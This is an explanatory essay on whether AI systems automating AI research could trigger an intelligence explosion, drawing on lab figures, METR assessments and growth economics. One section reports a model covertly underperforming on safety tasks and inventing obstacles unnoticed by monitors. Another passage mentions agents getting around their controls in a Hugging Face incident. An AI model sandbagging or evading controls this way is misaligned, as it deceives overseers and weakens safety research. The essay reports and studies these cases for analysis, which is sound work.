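In July, Narayanan said that AI seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific creativity, except possibly in a few narrow areas of mathematics. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and the news spooked many in the industry, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. Other people or a program can check a proof, so the result fits the distinction between verifiable and open-ended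 tasks. But it weakens Narayanan's claim about creativity, which he had offered as a hypothesis that needed testing.

### Others who doubt an intelligence explosion

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects AI to automate much of the engineering and routine experimentation in his field, but he doubts that progress will rapidly accelerate. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in his newsletter, Interconnects, he predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because each round of self-improvement loses some of its effect.

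Part of his reasoning resembles the chasm argument. He argues that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on test data, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together. He adds that a model that scores better is not always more useful. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, about software that would design neural networks automatically, but the software never changed his job.

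Lambert also thinks that adding agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. AI managers could do this instead, but he expects them to hit the same problem, partly because copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas. Finally, people decide who gets the computing power, and he thinks a company is unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth to AI systems working entirely alone. A company afraid of losing a race could decide differently.

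The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi object to the whole idea. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), they trace today's debate to 1990s science fiction, especially Vernor Vinge's "Singularity", in which AI rapidly surpasses human intelligence and either eliminates people or serves them. They call it a scandal that this dream still shapes the debate, and deny that artificial general intelligence promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". Their history may explain why the idea appeals to people in Silicon Valley, but it can't show that the idea is false. I. J. Good had also made the argument in 1965, long before Vinge's essays.

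### Why capability is not the same as power

The later premises of the risk argument concern control. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. They describe a feared sequence in which AI systems become more capable and so gain power, and then people lose control of them. Those who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about stopping the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, which aims to make even a very powerful system act in people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

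This makes it less important whether a model has unintended aims. Narayanan says the often-imagined future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy even if the systems were aligned. He says people should refuse to let it happen.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe many controls that work outside the model. Developers and users can audit and monitor a system, install circuit breakers that halt it when something looks wrong, and give it only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people using AI to keep up with AI alone in most areas, with exceptions such as chess. For example, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

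Narayanan takes seriously the worry that people will lose track of AI's work. He warns researchers against using agents as black boxes, and calls automated peer review a trap because it would let AI systems set the direction of research. But he thinks people can avoid this by moving their effort from building systems to evaluating them. Kokotajlo expects researchers to end up like a distant board of directors, whereas Narayanan compares them to the crew of a modern ship, who steer but no longer row.

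External controls work only if operators use them and AI systems cannot get around them. OpenAI's agents got around their controls in the Hugging Face incident, though stricter isolation might have prevented this. The incident shows that AI systems can sometimes take power that nobody has given them, so a policy of withholding power has to cover security as well as decisions about where to use AI.

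### The reply that AI laboratories have the least friction

Someone can accept that hospitals and courts will adopt AI slowly and still argue that an AI company faces far fewer obstacles. Its research is mostly digital, its staff are keen to use the tools, and it needs no clinical trial before changing its own code. It also controls the computers on which its agents work. The first feedback loop would therefore run where institutions slow it least, and could produce much more capable systems before the rest of the economy had absorbed the current ones.

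In the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), the policy analyst Dean Ball predicted that within a year or two, each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems that run around the clock. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, also disputes that AI will spread slowly and that there are limits on how fast it can progress, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan's own remarks partly support this objection, since he told his audience that AI researchers had faced the question of how to adapt to AI before lawyers and journalists did.

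*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises another objection. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies, since slow early adoption would look much the same whether or not an intelligence explosion followed.

Sceptics argue that laboratories have their own bottlenecks, including the need for the judgment that agents lacked in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, and perhaps limited computing power. They also argue that even if AI did speed up its own development, the hardest obstacles would remain outside the laboratory. A company can't compute the result of a drug trial that needs thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, and no amount of intelligence would make it possible to predict the exact weather a year ahead, because weather is chaotic.

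These answers work well against the idea that a laboratory breakthrough would put everyone out of work within months. They are much weaker against a system that breaks into computers, because an attack does not depend on its victims adopting anything. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* explains that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse is a separate one, based on resilience rather than slow adoption. It also acknowledges that many readers accept their economics but not their views on safety.

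### Resilience as a policy

Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, a hospital with good offline backups can restore its records after a cyberattack, whichever AI model the attackers used. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. They consider nonproliferation fragile because it relies on a single point of control, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when attackers have them.

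They treat alignment as one defence among several and call resilience the most neglected. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* expresses much of the same concern about powerful AI and describes a similar imbalance, with detailed plans for building and aligning more capable systems but little discussion of how to prepare society for them.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, with harms probably like those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. They also warned that governments that fail to invest in resilience may later need more burdensome and less effective measures.

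Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to slow AI research as well as prepare society for it. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. How far society can rely on resilience depends partly on how quickly automated research would produce new threats. A hospital can improve its backups in a few months, but building the capacity to make and distribute vaccines quickly takes much longer.

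## How much AI research AI systems already do

The first premise of the case for danger is that AI systems are taking over AI research. This is now partly measurable, because Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures from their own research teams. The figures cover lines of code, finished tasks, hours of agent work and the rate at which models improve. These measures can diverge widely. For example, a company whose agents write nearly all its code may still be improving its models only a little faster than before.

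### Who writes the code

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic in *When AI builds itself*. Chan and colleagues date the starting figure to January 2025, the month before the release. By September 2026 the share had passed 90%, according to a securities filing reported by Infobae in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

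The 80% figure covers lines of code that reached production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The company's leaders had already been quoting 90% or more, because they included scripts and experimental code. Part of the later rise could therefore come from a different way of counting.

The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers each merge per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic called the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The securities filing then reported more than 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter. If both figures use the same definition, the typical engineer's code output rose more than fivefold in three months, and it is hard to believe that engineers became five times as useful in that time.

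Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude produced over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would never have spent four years of an engineer's time on this, so its gain was the value of the fixes rather than the time saved.

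In October 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A few months later, a team at OpenAI reported a much larger gain. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product in which agents wrote every line, including the tests and documentation, and estimates that this took about a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand. The team started from nothing and organised all its work around agents, which is easier than speeding up research that depends on an existing codebase and scarce chips.

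### Why code share overstates the speed-up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days. The other 20 days of work take as long as before, so the project takes 28 days and the whole speeds up by 100/28, or about 3.6 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster, the speed-up of the whole is

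1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up of that share | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 times | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 80% | unlimited | 5 times |
| 95% | 10 times | 6.9 times |

Even if AI did its 80 days of work instantly, the project would still take 20 days. If AI did that work in 8 days, the project would take 28 days, and the work AI didn't speed up would fill 71% of the time, up from 20%.

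Writing code is only part of research, so the share of code that AI writes is not *p*. If coding takes 40 of the 100 days and AI writes all the code ten times faster, the whole project speeds up by only about 1.6 times. Researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and work out what the results mean. More code can also slow the rest of the work down. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

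The formula can also understate the benefit of AI, because it assumes that the project stays the same. Researchers with good agents may test ideas they would previously have dismissed as too much trouble, and one of those ideas may be important.

### What staff estimate and what trials measure

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower but found it plausible that many technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

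Developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can be wrong. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, ran a trial in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on 246 tasks in codebases they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

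That result describes tools that are now long out of date. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the margin of error still included no effect. Many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed the work AI helped with most. The gap between the developers' estimates and METR's timings is still relevant because it shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed-up. METR (2026) cited its earlier research on this problem in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that the report's staff survey was weak evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

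Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fourfold productivity gain would speed up Anthropic's progress more than the company estimated. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or staff working about 40 times faster. Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold speed-up of their labour would be enough, and understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eightfold. By either estimate, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic a good part of the way to doubling its pace, so either staff overestimated their gains or the company underestimated their effect on its progress.

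Since few developers now want to work without AI, METR has tried comparing one model with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a trained model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot is a fair test of how much the newer model adds, but it covers a single task with an obvious score, and it can't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

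Anthropic runs a similar test with no people involved. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-times result as a gain for real training runs, since it depends on how much the starting code can be improved. But the comparison between models is sound because they all start with the same code.

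### How much of the research Claude leads

In September Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure that covers more than code. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in them on a scale from AL0 (AI does nothing) to AL5 (AI works with no human involvement). The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

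By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August. Leading means doing most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached AL5. IT之家 reports that Claude led under 1% in February, while Chan and colleagues report 1% in March. Both can be right if the share was just below 1% in February and about 1% in March. Nearly all the growth would then have happened in the five months from March to August.

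The growth is striking, but Claude models studied the work and rated it, so any shared tendency to exaggerate or play down AI's part would bias the result. The share of tasks that Claude leads also doesn't measure how important those tasks are. Claude could lead a quarter of the work but have little part in the few decisions that determine whether the next model is good.

Anthropic's figures on oversight show that the company already depends mostly on AI for systematic checks of its agents' work. One automated monitor checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further inspection, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Anthropic's staff also see agents' work when they use it.

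### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI estimates how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers actually give them. It groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, compares March with October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for tasks that agents completed with no human intervention:

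| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely by kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code.

An earlier instalment, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains how the company had made such estimates until then. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably removed much open-ended research, where it can be hard to tell whether an attempt worked. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. If they hand over harder work as agents improve, the figures understate the improvement, and if they learn to avoid delegating what agents do badly, the figures overstate it.

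OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

In June 2026, the total running time of AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation passed the total working time of its staff. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. The median researcher was then using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and by October this had risen to $2,400. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day. These figures measure effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless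 approach still adds a full workday to the total.

Some evidence also suggests that the agents' work is useful. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025, though its researchers also had more computing power. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But high-level planning was still a very small share of what the agents wrote, and people continued to set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

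### How long a task models can complete

METR's time horizons can be used to compare companies' models without relying on internal data. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, usually with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes on software tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. The last increase was eightfold, equivalent to doubling every four months.

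METR then began to run out of hard tasks. It estimated that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what its tests could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's updated results. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgment than at coding.

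A model with a time horizon of 16 hours fails half of the tasks that would take a person 16 hours, so the figure does not show that it could replace an employee for two working days. The test also uses tasks that someone can describe fully in advance and check afterwards, whereas an employee's work often depends on colleagues and unwritten knowledge. The longest tasks add another source of error, because METR relies on estimates of how long they would take a person.

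In November, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of employees (*Our latest work*). The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmark performance.

### Choosing what to work on

If AI systems can carry out experiments but not choose them, the pace of AI research is still limited by people. Anthropic tested how well models choose next steps, using real research sessions from early 2026. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

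Anthropic had chosen moments when the researchers did badly. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A model that replaced the researcher at every step would therefore correct some mistakes and spoil many good decisions. At present, these results support using Claude for a second opinion more than letting it run the project.

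Agents did much better on one research problem with a clear score. The problem was how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two Anthropic researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

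Agents do worse when they have to decide for themselves what counts as a good result. The two rejected papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues are one example. Another comes from METR's November tests, in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and its staff considered none of them useful.

Judging other people's ideas is also hard for models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With this sample size, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the best model may have been only slightly better than guessing. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reported a rerun with three newer models,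 two of which scored near chance and one below it. The sample is too small to show that models are getting worse, but there is no sign of the rapid improvement seen in coding.

Anthropic argues that this weakness matters less than it seems. New ideas on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never develops good research judgment, each person could direct much more work than before. This is plausible, but it also makes the remaining human decisions more important, because a researcher with a hundred agents can waste far more computing power on a bad idea than one working alone.

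### Weaker work on safety research

Automated research may also fall short because a model does not do its best. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research into making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capability framing.

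OpenAI found essentially no such gap in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In Astra, the gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, could reasonably raise such doubts, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing would arguably have been right in many of these cases.

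This is a reason to doubt that automated safety research will keep pace with automated capabilities research. In these tests, the same model completed over a third less of the work when the purpose was safety. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and a company that counted only agent workdays would not have noticed the difference. The finding is also relevant to the fourth premise of the case for danger, that some AI systems may have aims their developers did not intend, but the tests do not show that Astra had any plan beyond its immediate tasks.

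### Whether progress itself has sped up

The most direct evidence comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimate that the company was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced the finding without limiting it to well-specified tasks, describing Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

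*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

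The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate their later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. That is a large effect, but far smaller than one would expect from the figures for code. This is consistent with partial automation, where the work that AI does not speed up limits the overall gain. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training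 entirely by itself, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR took no payment for the work, but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

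Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

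The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible as a measurement, but it can matter because companies attach safety commitments to thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

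## Whether automated research would keep accelerating

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace while people still direct most of the research. If AI systems took over the rest of the work, the pace would probably jump again. It could then settle at the new level, keep rising, or fall back as discoveries became harder to make. The second premise of the case for danger, that automation may compound, depends on which of these happens. No company has automated all its research, so economists have to rely on an equation and the history of AI and other technologies.

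### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe how new ideas make economies grow. To apply it to AI, let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a company gets from a given amount of computing power. As Ord writes it, efficiency improves at the speed

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The other two symbols describe why more research does not always bring proportionally more progress:

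- λ (lambda) measures duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.75, they make it only about 1.7 times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work or get in one another's way.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above 0, a research team of fixed size improves efficiency by a smaller percentage each year.

When people do all the research, growth therefore slows down unless the workforce keeps expanding. Automation gives the workforce a new way to expand. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power they run on, C, multiplied by their efficiency:

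L = C × A

A company that doubles the efficiency of its software can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate. With computing power fixed, this rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates. If β is larger, efficiency still improves, but its growth rate falls. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort, so the threshold for r is 1.

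Ord uses r for the exponent, 1 + λ − β. This exponent and the r in most other papers pass 1 at the same point but differ elsewhere, so an r of 1.25 in Ord's paper does not mean the same thing as 1.25 in those papers.

The equation describes AI researchers becoming cheaper and more numerous, but not more intelligent. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, since a company could also work on making its systems more intelligent whenever that would help more.

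### An example with numbers

Suppose a company has just automated all its research. Its computing power is fixed, and the efficiency of its software is growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. Let λ be 0.75 and β be 0.5, so that r is 1.5. The growth rate then rises with A^0.25, the fourth root of efficiency, so efficiency has to improve 10,000-fold before the pace is ten times what it was at the start. Solving the equation gives the number of years needed to reach any level of efficiency A, counting the starting level as 1:

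t = (1 − A^(−0.25)) / (0.25 × ln 3)

For a 10,000-fold improvement, this is about 3.3 years. Without any acceleration, it would take 8.4 years.

If β is instead 0.9, ideas become harder to find at a faster rate, r falls to 0.83, and growth slows. The table compares the two cases. "Pace" means the percentage growth rate relative to the rate at the start.

| Efficiency relative to the start | Years needed if β = 0.5 | Pace by then | Years needed if β = 0.9 | Pace by then |
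|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.6 | 1.8 times | 2.5 | 0.7 times |
| 100 times | 2.5 | 3.2 times | 6.0 | 0.5 times |
| 1,000 times | 3.0 | 5.6 times | 11.0 | 0.35 times |
| 10,000 times | 3.3 | 10 times | 18.1 | 0.25 times |

For the first year or two, an outsider might struggle to tell the two companies apart. After 3.3 years, one has improved its software 10,000-fold and the other about 18-fold. An 18-fold improvement is still a lot, so an r below 1 doesn't mean that progress stops or is easy to manage.

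Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace would increase tenfold sooner, in about 17 months. Like the example, their calculation assumes full automation, fixed computing power and no shortage of data, but it uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 and starts with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, more than a sixfold gain per year. That starting rate alone would shorten the example's 3.3 years to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference comes from the gap between λ and β, which is 0.39 in their calculation and 0.25 in the example. With the wider gap, efficiency has to improve only about 370-fold before the pace is ten times as high.

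Their r is about 1.4, slightly lower than in the example, even though their progress accelerates faster. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also depends on the gap and the starting rate.

A λ of 1.40 is strange, because it means doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Historical data give a much better estimate of the ratio between λ and β than of either number alone, so it is reasonable to keep the ratio and lower λ to 1, which lengthens the 17 months to about 23. Chan and colleagues' conclusion still holds after this change, but it would not hold if r were below 1.

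### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from periods of steady progress. If efficiency grows at a constant rate while the workforce expands, the added workers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. r then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the workforce. For example, r is 2 in a field where efficiency doubles twice each time the workforce doubles.

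Chan and colleagues rely on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for three subfields of AI. Ho and Whitfill measured each subfield's workforce by the number of people publishing papers in it, and compared the workforce's growth with the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, but of the three 90% intervals, only the one for language models was entirely above 1. The interval for reinforcement learning ran from 0.38 to 2.71.

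Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these figures with other published estimates and adds a new one:

| Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (another estimate) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
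| Running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Older estimates measure how much less computing power it takes to *train* a model of a given quality, but the number of AI systems a company can use as researchers depends on how much it takes to *run* them. Tadepalli's new estimate therefore gives most weight to the decline in the computing power needed to run models, an efficiency gain estimated at about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Because the two rates are so close, the estimate of r is barely above 1.

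Other problems could make these estimates too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some advances bring much larger gains when a company has a lot of it. Chan and colleagues give the transformer as an example. If researchers credit such gains to better ideas alone, their r is too high for a world where computing power is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements from post-training and from the software around the model, which could make them too low. Counting authors could bias the result either way, because researchers borrow ideas from neighbouring fields that the count leaves out.

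The equation also may not hold during an intelligence explosion. Economists have tested equations like it where growth is a few percent a year, but in an intelligence explosion the workforce would grow many times faster than any in their data.

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is some evidence that progress would accelerate if nothing else limited it. But all except one of the ranges include values below 1, and the example shows how much the results differ above and below that value.

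### Whether computing power would run short

The equation so far includes only one input to research, labour. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and automating research would not give a company any more chips.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace computing power in research, which economists measure with σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution. When σ is above 1, a large workforce can make up for scarce chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully and running only the most promising ones. When σ is below 1, researchers and chips are complements, and adding more of one without the other eventually produces almost no further progress.

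Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion would require in each case, if only the software improves. In the notation used above, their conditions are:

- **σ above 1:** λ must be larger than β, so r must be above 1, as before.
- **σ equal to 1:** (1 − γ)λ must be larger than β, where γ is the weight of computing power in research. If γ were two thirds, r would have to be above 3, which is higher than every central estimate in the table.
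- **σ below 1:** β must be negative, which means that ideas get *easier* to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

Whitfill and Wu then estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee, as one would expect if the two inputs substitute well for each other. They get a σ of 2.58, which would make an explosion possible.

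Their other estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Chips got cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive. When computing power is measured by how many of these large experiments it can run, the companies did not replace staff with computing power at all, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

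More efficient software does not solve this problem. If a better algorithm halves the cost of an experiment, it also lets the company train a frontier model that is effectively twice as powerful. Near-frontier experiments then have to grow to match that model, so the company can still run only as many of them as before.

So the dispute is partly about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. A company that can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size can test a thousand ideas with the computing power of one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage does not change their conditions for an explosion. The advantage would have to keep growing, as it might if AI systems doing research became steadily better than people at predicting large results from small ones. Chan and colleagues say that researchers can already extrapolate from very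 small runs in some cases, and that better methods could plausibly be found, but they acknowledge that small experiments may reveal little about models that keep getting larger.

Neither estimate of σ deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu have 27 observations from four companies, and they pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They had no direct figures on research computing for most years, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the estimate based on large experiments, because it effectively fixes the number of experiments in advance. The other estimate has better data, but if raw computing power were what mattered, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer so much.

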